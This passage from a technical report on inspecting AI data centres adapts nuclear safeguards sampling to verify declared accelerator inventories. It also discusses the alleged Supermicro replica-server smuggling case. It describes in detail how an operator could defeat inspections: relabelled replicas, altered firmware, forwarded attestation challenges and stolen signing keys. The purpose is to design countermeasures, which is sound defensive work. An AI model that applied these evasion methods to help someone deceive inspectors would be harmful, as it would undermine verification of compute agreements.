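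| Accelerators that sighting can miss | Servers falsified (D) | Servers for functional test or teardown | Sighting only | Functional test | Teardown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to seven | 1,000 / 7, so 143 | 200 | 29 | 176 | 24 |
| Up to four | 1,000 / 4 = 250 | 115 | 114 | 91 | 24 |
| One | 1,000 / 1 = 1,000 | 29 | 200 | 5 | 24 |

All three plans use 229 servers and 24 teardowns, but the number of functional tests ranges from 5 to 176. Nested sampling fits its usual description here, with many low-effort tests and few high-effort ones, only if sighting is precise enough to detect that one or two accelerators are missing. If the inspector reads only the front label, most of the sample needs a functional test. Similarly, the spent fuel plan assigns the fewest assemblies to the three-second device.

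Sighting more servers would not reduce the number of functional tests and teardowns needed. The inspectorate could read the front label of all 12,500 servers and be certain to find any empty slots, but an operator who left one accelerator in each of 143 servers would pass every sighting. The inspectorate would still need 200 functional tests and teardowns to have a 90 per cent chance of catching that operator. If the operator has replicas good enough to pass sighting, the 29 servers that get only a sighting in the first plan also need a functional test.

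The figure of 24 teardowns depends on the smallest shortfall the functional test can detect. If the test could detect any shortfall above 5 per cent, the operator would have to falsify 2,500 servers, and 12 teardowns would be enough. An inspectorate with a small laboratory budget might therefore do better to improve its functional test than to pay for more laboratory work.

The closer approximation is also most useful for the teardown sample, because D is a tenth of the stratum. It gives 22 items instead of 24, the same as the exact calculation. An inspectorate that destroys hardware with each test should use the exact figure.

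A "teardown" in these plans is a laboratory examination that would expose any falsification in the server. The laboratory can open just one accelerator if the operator has replaced all eight with a slightly slower variant, but it may have to examine all eight if the operator has altered only one. For 24 servers, that could mean examining 192 accelerators instead of 24.

An operator is also unlikely to falsify servers so slightly, because slowing whole servers by 10 per cent would take 10,000 substitute accelerators. The 24 teardowns are therefore harder to justify than the functional tests, at least as a check on computing capacity.

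A stricter goal quantity makes the whole plan much larger. At 160 accelerators, the share of the inventory that corresponds to 8 kg in the spent fuel pond, D for total removal falls from 125 to 20. If sighting can miss up to seven accelerators, 169 items then receive only a sighting, 1,047 a functional test and 144 a teardown, about six times as many of each. The choice of goal quantity therefore deserves at least as much argument as the choice of tests.

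### Fewest costly tests, lowest cost or best detection

Planners can divide a sample with different goals in mind. A nested plan first minimizes the number of the costliest tests, then the number of middle tests, and finally the number of the cheapest. Krieger and colleagues call such a plan optimal if it meets the target.

An inspectorate with a budget might prefer to minimise the total cost. With the assumptions used so far, it would choose the same plan. Let the cheap, middle and costly tests cost c₁, c₂ and c₃ each, and let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the numbers of items that get them. The total cost is then:

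c₁ × (n₁ + n₂ + n₃) + (c₂ − c₁) × (n₂ + n₃) + (c₃ − c₂) × n₃

The nested plan makes each sum in brackets, and n₃ itself, as small as the target allows, so no other plan can cost less as long as the more precise test is always the more expensive one. The inspectorate only needs to know how the tests rank by price.

Dropping a test can be cheaper if it has a large fixed cost. In the plan with 200 sightings, 5 functional tests and 24 teardowns, inspectors might have to bring special equipment for only five tests. They could instead send those five servers to the laboratory too, for a total of 29 teardowns. This would be cheaper if transporting and setting up the equipment cost more than the difference in cost between five teardowns and five functional tests.

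The result also changes if a test does not have a sharp detection limit. The calculation assumes that the functional test never detects a 10 per cent shortfall. If it instead detected one 13 per cent of the time, and a tenth of the servers were falsified, each functional test would have a 1.3 per cent chance of detecting the falsification. The 176 functional tests in the first plan would then give a detection probability of 90 per cent without any teardowns. The operator could respond by taking less from each server, but would then have to falsify more of them.

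This saving is real only if the errors in different tests are independent. If a badly calibrated benchmark overstates the speed of every server, repeating it 176 times does not reduce the error. Lu and colleagues assume by default that errors are shared, which is the more cautious choice, though they also cover random errors. An inspectorate should probably keep doing some teardowns until it knows whether its functional test's errors are shared or random.

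Often the budget is set first, and the inspectorate wants the highest detection probability it can get within it. Pacific Northwest Laboratory, a US research centre, noted in an early analysis of uranium conversion and fuel fabrication plants that verifying all the material flowing through a plant can take inspectors a great deal of effort. The IAEA calls a sampling plan "optimized" when it accounts for limits on how many times inspectors can use each method.

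If total time is limited and each test has a sharp detection limit, the inspectorate can keep the nested plan and lower the target detection probability until the plan fits. In the pond with 2,500 assemblies, a 50 per cent target requires measuring 74 assemblies with the quick device, 203 with the digital device and 121 with tomography. That takes about 17.5 hours instead of 53. In the same time, inspectors using only tomography could measure about 150 assemblies and would have only a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one of four stripped assemblies.

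The illustrative site shows a similar drop. These plans assume that sighting can miss up to seven accelerators:

| Target | Sighting only | Functional test | Teardown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 176 | 24 |
| 50% | 9 | 54 | 7 |
| 20% | 3 | 17 | 3 |

Doing fewer than about three teardowns would not make sense. The IAEA manual recommends a working minimum of about three accurate measurements per stratum, even when the formula gives fewer, because inspectors learn little from a single comparison.

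Sometimes the limit applies to only one of the tests. Krieger and colleagues consider the pond of 2,000 assemblies when inspectors can make only 20 tomography measurements but can use the quick device on all the others. They calculate a detection probability of only about 2.8 per cent, even though every assembly is tested. Working directly from their formula gives nearer 3 per cent. The operator takes 95 of the 96 pins from three assemblies, a removal the quick device cannot recognise, and is caught only if one of the three is among the 20 measured by tomography.

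Also using the digital device on 27 assemblies would take less than half an hour and raise the detection probability slightly, to nearly 7 per cent. More use of either viewing device would not raise it further, because only tomography can catch an operator who takes 28 pins from each of seven assemblies.

If a laboratory can take only seven servers from the illustrative site, the inspectorate does not have to accept the same low chance of detection for every kind of diversion. It could use 29 sightings, 193 functional tests and 7 teardowns. This would keep a 90 per cent chance of detecting the removal of whole accelerators, but the chance of detecting 10 per cent shortfalls would fall to about 52 per cent. Those shortfalls are much harder for an operator to arrange, so this seems a better plan than lowering every target to 50 per cent. The inspectorate should then report both figures, because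 "90 per cent" would no longer describe the whole inspection.

### Drawing racks first and then servers

So far, every server has had the same chance of being selected, wherever it is. Inspectors may find it easier to choose racks first and then test some or all of the servers in each, as in the IAEA's two-stage plans. Auditors instead call a plan "two-stage" when they draw a second sample only if the first is inconclusive, as in the plans published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022).

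The illustrative site has 3,125 racks with four servers in each. Testing all four servers in a rack reduces walking and the number of racks the operator has to open. If the 125 missing servers came from 125 different racks, the formula would give 58 racks for a 90 per cent target, or 232 servers, which is almost the same as in the simple random sample.

But the operator decides which servers to remove. An operator who expects inspectors to test whole racks can empty whole racks, so that the 125 missing servers come from only 32 racks. The next table compares testing whole racks with choosing 229 racks and testing one random server in each, assuming that the test recognises every missing server.

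| Plan | Servers tested | Detection probability if the gaps are in 125 racks | Detection probability if the gaps are in 32 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four servers in 58 racks | 232 | 91% | 45% |
| One server in each of 229 racks | 229 | 90% | 91% |

The plans use nearly the same number of tests, but the one that samples fewer racks fails more than half the time against an operator who empties whole racks. Testing one server in each of many racks works well against both patterns.

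The formula also gives the minimum number of racks the inspectorate must visit. With N at 3,125 and D at 32, it needs 217 racks for a 90 per cent chance of choosing at least one affected rack, however many servers it tests in each. Two-stage sampling could save at most about a dozen rack visits at this site compared with testing one server in each of 229 racks. It would save more only if the inspectorate had another way to detect that whole racks were missing, such as a separate check of every rack.

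## Counting items and sighting serial numbers

An inspection should start with a check of every rack, because this takes little effort and doesn't depend on which servers are sampled. Inspectors first count every item, then find the sampled servers and read their markings. The steps below are routine in nuclear inspections and are adapted here to the illustrative site of 12,500 servers. They work well if the operator simply removes servers, but hardly at all if it leaves good replicas in their place.

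### From the declaration to the label

The operator hands over the complete list before the inspectorate draws its sample. If the sample were drawn first, an operator who learned of it could write a list that was correct only for the sampled servers. Both sides should sign a copy of the list so that neither can change it later.

A computer can then check all 12,500 entries with almost no effort. A serial number that appears twice means the operator has declared one machine as two or made a clerical error. Comparing the list with those from the operator's other sites reveals numbers declared in two places, and comparing it with the manufacturer's records reveals numbers that never existed or that belong to another model.

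Next, the operator lets no server or accelerator enter, leave or change places until the inspectors have finished, although the servers can keep computing. Without this freeze, staff could move servers from a room the inspectors have counted into one they have not. Urgent repairs can go ahead if an inspector watches.

Inspectors then count every server. The goal quantity of 125 servers is only 1 per cent of the site, so a 1 per cent counting error could hide a shortfall of that size. Counting rack by rack against a floor plan helps, because the inspector only has to check that each rack holds four servers, and any discrepancy can be traced to a particular rack. The count also reveals servers that are not on the list.

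The inspectorate draws its random sample from the list only at this point. It should release the sample one room at a time, so that staff cannot prepare the servers in other rooms. Inspectors walk to the declared position of each server themselves, because staff sent to fetch it could bring back a different machine. They should also choose a few servers on the floor and look them up in the list, to catch machines that it omits.

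Finally, the inspectors compare the label and model with the manufacturer's and shipper's records. Those records are more useful if they also list the serial numbers of the eight accelerators inside.

| Step | What it rules out | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the list before sampling | A list adjusted to fit the sample | A list that was false from the start |
| Check the whole list by computer | Duplicate and invented numbers | A valid number with no machine behind it |
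| Stop movements | Servers moved around ahead of the inspectors | Servers borrowed before the freeze |
| Count every server | Empty slots and unlisted servers | Anything that looks like a server |
| Find the sampled servers and read their labels | A correct total that includes the wrong machines | Relabelled servers |
| Compare markings with outside records | Labels that do not fit the machine's model or history | Genuine labels on replicas |

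Nobody appears to have published a measured time for inspecting a server, so an inspectorate would have to run trials. As a guess, counting might take 30 seconds per rack, and finding and photographing each sampled server might take five minutes. The count would then take 26 hours of work and the 229 sightings another 19, which three inspectors could finish in two days.

### Servers borrowed from another site

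A freeze comes too late if the operator trucked in servers from a second site the day before. If those servers kept their labels, inspectors would find serial numbers at the first site that the operator had declared at the second. To avoid this, the operator has to relabel the servers for the inspection and again for the return trip.

The IAEA counters borrowing by inspecting sites at the same time. To do the same here, inspectors would need to freeze the second site before a truck from it could reach the first, so a six-hour drive between the sites would give them a few hours' leeway. This does not help if the operator borrows from a company outside the agreement. Inspectors then have to recognise the borrowed machine by something other than its label.

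Short notice leaves the operator less time for trucking and relabelling. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement provides for 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice at others, but it lets the agency make some inspections unannounced. At some fuel fabrication plants, the operator regularly files declarations that it cannot alter afterwards, and inspectors come on random dates at short notice. A data center could file its server list in the same way. Short notice works less well against replicas, because an operator can build them once and keep them in a storeroom.

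### Seals and cameras

When inspectors leave, their knowledge of the inventory starts to go out of date. Seals and cameras slow this down. A seal shows whether someone has opened the container, though it does not keep anyone out. The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a small cap with random marks on the inside. The agency photographs the marks before use and checks them against the photographs when the seal comes back, so it can detect a copy with different marks.

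Sealing racks could reduce re-measurement. Suppose inspectors seal all 3,125 racks after the first inspection, and the operator opens 250 of them for repairs before the next one. The inspectorate treats the 1,000 servers in the opened racks as a separate stratum. If 125 of those servers are missing, it needs to test only 19 of the 1,000 for a 90 per cent chance of selecting at least one missing server.

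To take 125 servers from the other 2,875 racks, the operator would have to break into at least 32 of them, so inspectors check 200 seals. They should also retest some servers behind intact seals, in case someone has found a way to defeat the seal. At the low verification level of 0.2, they would retest 21 servers. The second inspection then involves 40 server tests and 200 seal checks, compared with 229 server tests without seals.

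The operator gains nothing by taking half from the opened racks and half from the sealed ones. The inspector's chance of missing each half is the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32, so the chance of missing both is still about 0.1.

The saving depends on how often hardware fails. If the operator had to open half the racks, inspectors would need to test 115 servers from those racks alone. Racks are also poor containers because they have removable side panels and cable openings, which inspectors would have to check along with the seal on the door. A seal preserves whatever was in the rack when it was applied, including any replica that the first inspection missed.

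Cameras are better suited to doors and loading docks. A server with eight accelerators can weigh more than 100 kg, so a camera has a good chance of recording the removal of 125 servers. But a single accelerator fits in a bag, so cameras protect better against the loss of whole servers than against partial defects.

### The Supermicro case

The main evidence on serial-number sighting comes from the US smuggling case involving replica servers. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro Computer (Supermicro); Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

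According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The defendants allegedly diverted massive quantities of servers to China and staged thousands of non-working replicas where the company claimed to be storing its purchases.

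Some of these replicas allegedly stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. The defendants then allegedly reused some of them for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates this inspection to December 2025. Before the inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them at work. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer during the visit.

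The US Department of Justice describes the staging as "an attempt to pass" the inspection and does not say whether the officer was fooled, so the case gives no measured identification probability. But if the allegations are true, people with billions of dollars at stake expected that putting labels on replicas would be enough to pass the inspection.

The amounts are large compared with the illustrative goal quantity. Prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. If each server cost only as much as its eight accelerators, about $250,000 at MIRI's price for H100s, that would be about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 accelerators. The true number is probably lower, because a server costs more than its accelerators and some models are more expensive than the H100. But a quarter of 16,000 would still be four times the goal quantity.

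*How prosecutors allege* reports further allegations that Chang worked with the company's executives to manage access during audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases suggesting that the company had room for all the servers it was buying. An inspectorate should therefore choose its own inspectors and route through the building. It should also get shipping records from more than one company, because two of the defendants worked for the manufacturer, and a check against the manufacturer's records is weak if its staff are part of the scheme.

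A review of paperwork also missed the alleged scheme. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an internal investigation in 2024 examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at Supermicro knew of any diversion. The dates in the court records indicate that the alleged scheme was already under way by then.

Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty at first (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*). On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. *US probes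 if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products* (The Straits Times, after mid-November 2026) still reports that he pleaded not guilty.

Sun's plea does not prove the charges against the other two. Supermicro is not a defendant, and Gerut reports that an investigation led by the company's board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme.

### The plan when the operator has replicas

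Planners have reason to take replicas seriously even without a criminal conviction, because sighting serial numbers has a near-zero probability of identifying a good replica with a genuine label.

At the illustrative site, the sample stays at 229 servers and the teardowns at 24, but the other 205 servers all need a functional test.

| Plan | Sighting only | Functional test | Teardown | Chance of detecting 125 replicas |
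|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighting can miss one accelerator | 200 | 5 | 24 | 25% |
| Sighting can miss up to seven | 29 | 176 | 24 | 87% |
| Sighting can miss a whole replica | 0 | 205 | 24 | 90% |

The last column shows the results if functional tests and teardowns detect every replica. The plan that looked cheapest does worst because only 29 of its 229 checks can detect a replica that passes sighting.

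Inspectors still have to sight every server in the sample, if only to confirm that they are testing the right machine. Counting and sighting also force the operator to build replicas instead of leaving empty slots. Building replicas costs money and creates evidence, such as the surveillance footage in the Supermicro case.

### Making sighting harder to fool

An inspectorate could strengthen sighting in several ways, short of a full functional test:

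| Remedy | What the operator then has to fake | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the chassis | Circuit boards and eight heatsinks | The operator shuts the server down and slides it out |
| Weighing | The right weight | A scale and lifting gear; quick for boxed servers, slow for racked ones |
| Reading the electronic serial number | A small working controller that gives the right number | Standby power, a cable and a reader that the inspectorate trusts |
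| Marks that cannot be moved | A random pattern recorded at the factory | Someone has to apply and record each mark before shipment |

Weighing is the easiest check to defeat, because the operator can put steel in the replica. It would still expose hollow shells, and it takes very little time when servers are boxed on pallets.

Opening the chassis is the only one of the four tests that also reveals accelerators missing from a genuine server. But large heatsinks usually cover the accelerators, and someone who has never seen a real one may mistake a block of metal under a heatsink for it. If each server took 20 minutes, opening all 229 would take about 76 hours, and the operator would lose computing time on each.

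Most servers have a small management controller that runs on standby power and stores a serial number. A replica without working electronics can't return a number. Inspectors should plug their reader directly into the server, because the operator controls the network and could program another computer to answer in the server's place. An operator could also put a cheap controller with a copied number in a replica, since the stored number can be changed on many servers. A cryptographic identity, in which the chip proves that it holds a secret key, would be much harder to copy.

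A label that tears when peeled off could not have been removed intact with a hair dryer, but the operator might print a new one. A random pattern in the material itself, photographed at the factory like the marks inside an IAEA seal, is harder to forge. The mark has to be on the accelerators, because an operator could leave a marked chassis in the rack and remove everything of value. Inspectors would therefore have to open the server to read it. Marking hardware already in use also helps little, because inspectors would first have to establish that each machine is genuine.

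Using a weak remedy on more servers may not make up for its weakness, because replicas from the same workshop will probably look alike, so an inspector is likely to recognise all of them or none. If the inspector has an even chance of recognising the design, the detection probability cannot exceed 50 per cent, however many servers the inspector opens. If opening the chassis instead exposed each replica half the time, independently of the others, 457 openings would detect as much as 229 functional tests. None of these remedies is yet a good reason to cut the 205 functional tests.

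Replicas are also harder to hide among running servers than in a storeroom. A server with eight H100s can draw around 10 kW and blows out hot air that an inspector can feel by hand, so an operator would have to put a heater in each replica to imitate it. The replicas in the Supermicro case allegedly sat in boxes in a warehouse, where nobody expects a server to be warm. The inspectorate should therefore require the operator to unpack and power up any stored server that inspectors select.

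## Powering up servers and testing them

If the operator might have good replicas, 205 of the 229 sampled servers at the illustrative site need a powered functional test. Inspectors switch on each of these servers and check whether it contains eight working accelerators with the declared memory and speed. Data-center staff already run similar tests to find broken hardware, but they trust the machine's own software, which an inspector cannot do. The procedure below combines manufacturers' diagnostics with ideas from proposals for verifying AI agreements, and no inspectorate has tried it.

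### The test step by step

Testing a powered-up server depends heavily on its firmware and its accelerators' signing keys. Firmware is the built-in software that starts a device and reports what the device is. A signing key is a secret number that an accelerator stores and uses to prove its identity.

| Step | Defect it reveals | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate the server | None by itself, but it stops other machines from helping | There is no hidden radio or cable |
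| 2. Start it from the inspectorate's software | A replica with no working computer inside | The server's firmware really loads that software |
| 3. Read the device identities | Missing accelerators and undisguised lesser models | The accelerators' firmware reports the truth |
| 4. Request a signed proof of identity | Copied serial numbers and altered firmware | The signing keys are still secret and the manufacturer is honest |
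| 5. Fill the memory | Less memory than declared | Nothing about signing keys or honest firmware, if inspectors supply the data and time the replies |
| 6. Run a timed computation | Slower accelerators | The same as for memory |
| 7. Record the power draw | Computing done somewhere else | Nothing about signing keys or firmware, if the meter belongs to the inspectorate |

To isolate a server, the operator moves its work elsewhere, erases the memory and takes out the drives. Inspectors then unplug every network cable, leaving only the power supply and one cable to their own computer. They start the server from a drive they brought. The server's firmware runs before anything on that drive, so altered firmware could in principle show the inspectors a simulated machine. They should therefore not rely on what the server reports about itself.

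The signed proof of identity is called device attestation. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer's forum post, describes how it works on Nvidia's Hopper accelerators, which include the H100. The inspector's computer generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and requests a report from the accelerator that includes it. A processor inside the accelerator signs the report, which also contains digital fingerprints of the firmware and driver. The inspector checks that the accelerator's certificate leads back to Nvidia, that the signature is valid and that the fingerprints match Nvidia's reference values. The nonce prevents the operator from replaying an old report.

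According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result includes the hardware model, a unique identifier, the firmware and driver versions, and whether debugging functions are on. It does not include measured speed or memory size, so inspectors have to test those themselves.

Inspectors test the memory by filling it with random data, which an accelerator cannot compress. The data should come from the inspectors' own computer, because if the server generated it from a short starting number, altered firmware could recreate any part on request instead of storing it. Eight accelerators with 80 GB each hold 640 GB, which takes about a minute to load at 10 GB per second. Inspectors then ask each accelerator for a checksum of its whole memory, calculated with a new random number, and time the reply. If some of the data were stored in the server's main memory, the accelerator would have to fetch it over a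 much slower connection and the reply would be late.

Matrix multiplication suits the timed computation because it makes up most of AI training and its result takes far less work to check than to produce. Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns takes about 1.1 trillion operations, or about a millisecond at an H100's rated speed. To check that A × B = C, an inspector picks a random list of zeros and ones, x, and compares A × (B × x) with C × x, which takes about 2,700 times fewer operations than the multiplication. In exact arithmetic, a wrong answer passes one such check at most half the time, so it passes ten at most about once in a thousand times.

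The server should send a short digest of every answer immediately, before inspectors choose a few answers to check in full. Otherwise it could skip most of the work. Inspectors must also limit how much rounding error they accept. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a slower accelerator might pass the test by calculating less precisely.

All eight accelerators have to run at the same time. If inspectors tested them one by one, a single genuine accelerator in the server could produce the passing results for all eight tests.

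The power meter gives only a rough check. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), a study of speed variation in Meta's data centers, found that identical A100s, the generation before the H100, could differ in power draw by about 140 watts during the same computation. But if a server returns correct answers at full speed while drawing a tenth of the expected 10 kW, other hardware is almost certainly doing some of the computation.

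### Time per server

Nvidia's management software for data centers, DCGM, includes diagnostics at four levels. NVIDIA's *DCGM Diagnostics* gives these run times for Hopper servers with eight accelerators:

| Level | What it adds to the level before | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software checks | Under 2.5 seconds |
| 2 | Memory, memory speed and connections | Under 10.5 minutes |
| 3 | Sustained computation, power draw and communication between accelerators | Under 35 minutes |
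| 4 | A longer memory test and sudden changes in power | Under 2 hours 15 minutes |

According to Dell's *PowerEdge* support pages, the fourth level takes around an hour and a half, depending on the type and number of accelerators.

An inspectorate can use these times for planning, but it should not use the diagnostics unchanged, because Nvidia designed them to find faults rather than fraud. One setting compares each accelerator's speed with the average for the same server, so eight equally slow substitutes would pass. Other checks use limits from a settings file that the operator could edit. NVIDIA's *Diagnostics* also warns that because the tests run inside the installed software, a failure may come from the host computer, the cooling or the power supply instead of the accelerator.

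The third level is closest to what inspectors need. Suppose, as a guess, that clearing and isolating a server takes 20 minutes, starting it takes 10, reading and checking identities takes 5, and returning it to service takes 20. Adding 35 minutes of tests brings the total to 90 minutes per server. If inspectors test ten servers at once, 205 servers take 21 rounds, or about 32 hours. The fourth level would take more than twice as long.

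### How much honest accelerators differ

Accelerators of the same model do not all run at the same speed. Manufacturing leaves small differences between them, and each one slows itself down when it gets too hot or draws too much power. An inspectorate has to know how much speeds vary for these reasons before it can decide how large a shortfall is suspicious.

Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, measured more than 90 per cent of the accelerators in each of five large computing clusters. Excluding outliers, matrix multiplication times within a cluster varied over a range of 7 to 9 per cent. If the times are normally distributed, this range spans about 5.4 standard deviations, so 8 per cent corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 per cent. Some outliers took up to 1.5 times as long as the median, which an inspector would read as a 33 per cent shortfall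 in speed.

These were mostly accelerators from before the H100. Golden and colleagues tested more than 20,000 accelerators from several Nvidia generations and found that they varied by 1.6 to 14 per cent, depending on the hardware and the setting. When they repeated the same computation a thousand times on one accelerator, it varied by 1 to 6.5 per cent. They also recorded the average clock speeds of 286,212 fully occupied H100s, which ranged from about 945 to 1,980 MHz, so some genuine H100s ran at less than half the clock speed of others.

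A test of raw speed would make those slow accelerators look like fakes. Inspectors could instead divide the measured speed by the clock speed, since Sinha and colleagues found that on one cluster, clock speed accounted for nearly all the differences in computing time. But the clock reading comes from the accelerator's firmware, and altered firmware could report a falsely low clock speed so that a slow substitute passes the test. Inspectors should compare the reading with the power draw, and retest a slow accelerator after improving its cooling.

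Repeating the test on the same accelerator averages out variation between runs but not differences between accelerators. *PAL* (2024), a study of how to assign work in clusters with uneven accelerators, reports that slow accelerators stay slow and that temperature does not explain all the differences. Speed varies much less on memory-bound work. Sinha and colleagues found variation of only about 1 per cent in one such program, so a test of memory speed could detect smaller shortfalls than a test of computing speed.

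The examples below assume a standard deviation of 3 per cent for a server's measured capacity. That is twice the figure derived from Sinha and colleagues' typical result, but it would be too low for a site with poor cooling. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) reports that the sustained clock speeds of two H100 servers differed by 3.8 per cent, which is close to the average difference of 3.4 per cent that our assumption implies for two servers picked at random. One pair is weak evidence, and an inspectorate would have to run its own trials.

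Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, give an idea of how large those trials should be. In their simulations, four past measurements from two inspections were probably too few to estimate measurement error well. They consider it affordable to measure ten items from each of three or five inspections. For accelerators, that would mean testing 30 to 50 servers known to be genuine, spread over several visits or sites.

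### Setting the alarm threshold

For single items, IAEA inspectors set the alarm threshold at about three standard deviations of the operator's and inspector's combined measurement error, according to Burr and colleagues. With the standard deviation assumed here, 3 per cent, a measured shortfall of 9 per cent triggers an alarm. A correctly declared server would then cause a false alarm in about one test in 740.

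The chance of identifying a real shortfall of s per cent is the chance that the measured value exceeds 9:

p = Φ((s − 9) / 3)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of results below a given number of standard deviations. A server with a 15 per cent shortfall is two standard deviations beyond the threshold, so the test detects it 97.7 per cent of the time. It detects a 10 per cent shortfall about 63 per cent of the time and a 6 per cent shortfall about 16 per cent of the time.

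Inspectors should apply a threshold to each accelerator as well as to the whole server. If an operator replaces one of eight accelerators with one that is half as fast, the server loses only 6.25 per cent of its capacity and will usually pass. The replacement, tested on its own, shows a 50 per cent shortfall. Testing each accelerator also causes more false alarms, because a correctly declared server then has eight chances to trigger one. The total chance is about 1 per cent per server if the errors are independent.

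### What the 10 per cent rule hides

The sampling plan assumed that the functional test misses every shortfall of up to 10 per cent and catches every larger one, but a real test's chance of detecting a shortfall falls gradually as the shortfall gets smaller.

Burr and colleagues show how to allow for this exactly. For each possible number of defective items in the sample, planners multiply the chance of drawing that many by the chance that the test misses all of them, then add the products. In the earlier example, where inspectors sampled three of ten servers and two of the ten were falsified, the chance of drawing neither falsified server was 0.47. If the test recognises each falsified server only 63 per cent of the time, the chance of missing the diversion rises to 0.65.

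For a large stratum, and if errors in different servers are independent, a simple formula comes close:

n = (N / p) × (1 − β^(1/D))

This is the IAEA formula divided by the identification probability, p. For the illustrative site and a 90 per cent target, it gives:

| Shortfall in each falsified server | Servers falsified (D) | Chance of identifying one | Tests needed if the test never missed | Tests needed with this test |
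|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 834 | 97.7% | 35 | 36 |
| 12.5% | 1,000 | 88% | 29 | 33 |
| 10% | 1,250 | 63% | 24 | 37 |
| 6% | 2,084 | 16% | 14 | 88 |
| 4% | 3,125 | 5% | 10 | 193 |

The 10 per cent rule is too optimistic just above its limit, because it counts an 11 per cent shortfall as certain to cause an alarm when the test misses about a quarter of shortfalls that size. The IAEA manual's more cautious rule would put the limit at four standard deviations, or 12 per cent, and raise the number of teardowns from 24 to 28.

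Below the limit, the rule understates the value of functional tests. It assigns them no value against a 6 per cent shortfall, but 88 are enough, because the operator has to falsify so many servers that inspectors get many chances to find one. The plan with 205 functional tests would also cover a 4 per cent shortfall.

That result would not hold if the servers shared an error, for instance because the whole building was hot during the inspection. Burr and colleagues allow for this by splitting the error into a random part, which differs from item to item, and a systematic part, which all items in an inspection share.

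The effect can be large. Suppose the 3 per cent consists of a shared error of 2 per cent and a random error of about 2.2 per cent. (The squares of the errors add, not the errors themselves.) With 200 tests, the chance of detecting a 6 per cent shortfall falls from more than 99 per cent to about 76 per cent. An inspectorate can reduce the shared error by bringing a known genuine server and testing it in the same room.

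None of this matters much for the most likely frauds, because a replica or a server with missing accelerators falls short by far more than 9 per cent or doesn't start at all. The greater danger with replicas is that the operator fakes the test result.

### False reports and outside help

An operator with altered firmware can make a cheap accelerator report itself as an expensive one. Signed reports are meant to prevent this, but they work only if the signing key stays secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies extraction of a chip's private key as the main security problem for remote location checks, since anyone with the key can imitate the chip. Identity checks are vulnerable for the same reason.

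The best reply to this objection is that false reports do not make hardware faster, so the operator needs real computing capacity to pass if inspectors time the computation with their own clock and check the answers themselves. Altered firmware could still conceal changes that affect neither speed nor memory, and some of those changes are visible only inside the package.

A replica could also contain a small computer that forwards the inspectors' challenges to genuine accelerators in the next room and returns their answers. A signed report would not reveal this, because the genuine accelerator produces a genuine signature. A large computation would not prevent it either if the inputs come from a short random number and the answer is a short digest, since little data then has to be forwarded. Requiring large inputs and outputs makes forwarding harder, but only isolation stops it.

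Power readings help confirm the isolation. Inspectors can start and stop the computation without warning and check whether the server's power draw rises and falls with it. An operator who used a heater to make a replica seem warm would then have to put the heater under computer control.

An operator can also practise evasion methods in secret on copies of the inspection equipment and use only those that work reliably, as Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Such a method would probably work for all the replicas or for none. If there is a one in ten chance that the operator has found one, the 90 per cent detection probability for 125 replicas falls to about 83 per cent, even if the 24 teardowns still work. Varying the computations and their order between visits would make practice less useful, as would hiring specialists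 to attack the procedure before inspectors rely on it.

### Lost production

At 90 minutes per server, 205 tests take 2,460 accelerator-hours from the operator. The whole site produces that many in about a minute and a half, so the direct loss is tiny.

The indirect loss from interrupting a training run can be larger. Golden and colleagues explain that in large training runs, all the accelerators wait for the slowest one at every step. If inspectors take one server out of a run on 10,000 accelerators and restarting takes 15 minutes, the operator loses 2,500 accelerator-hours, more than it loses to all the tests combined. A random sample of 205 servers could interrupt the same run many times.

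The inspectorate can avoid most of this by letting the operator finish the current stage, save its progress and replace the selected servers with spares. Inspectors would have to watch the selected servers in the meantime, because an operator with an hour's warning could otherwise swap a replica for a genuine server. Removing all the selected servers in a run at the same time would also limit the run to one restart.

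### Protecting models and data

A server's memory and drives may hold an AI model worth far more than the hardware. The operator can protect the model by erasing the memory and removing the drives before the test. Inspectors do not need to see any of the operator's files because they are checking only the hardware.

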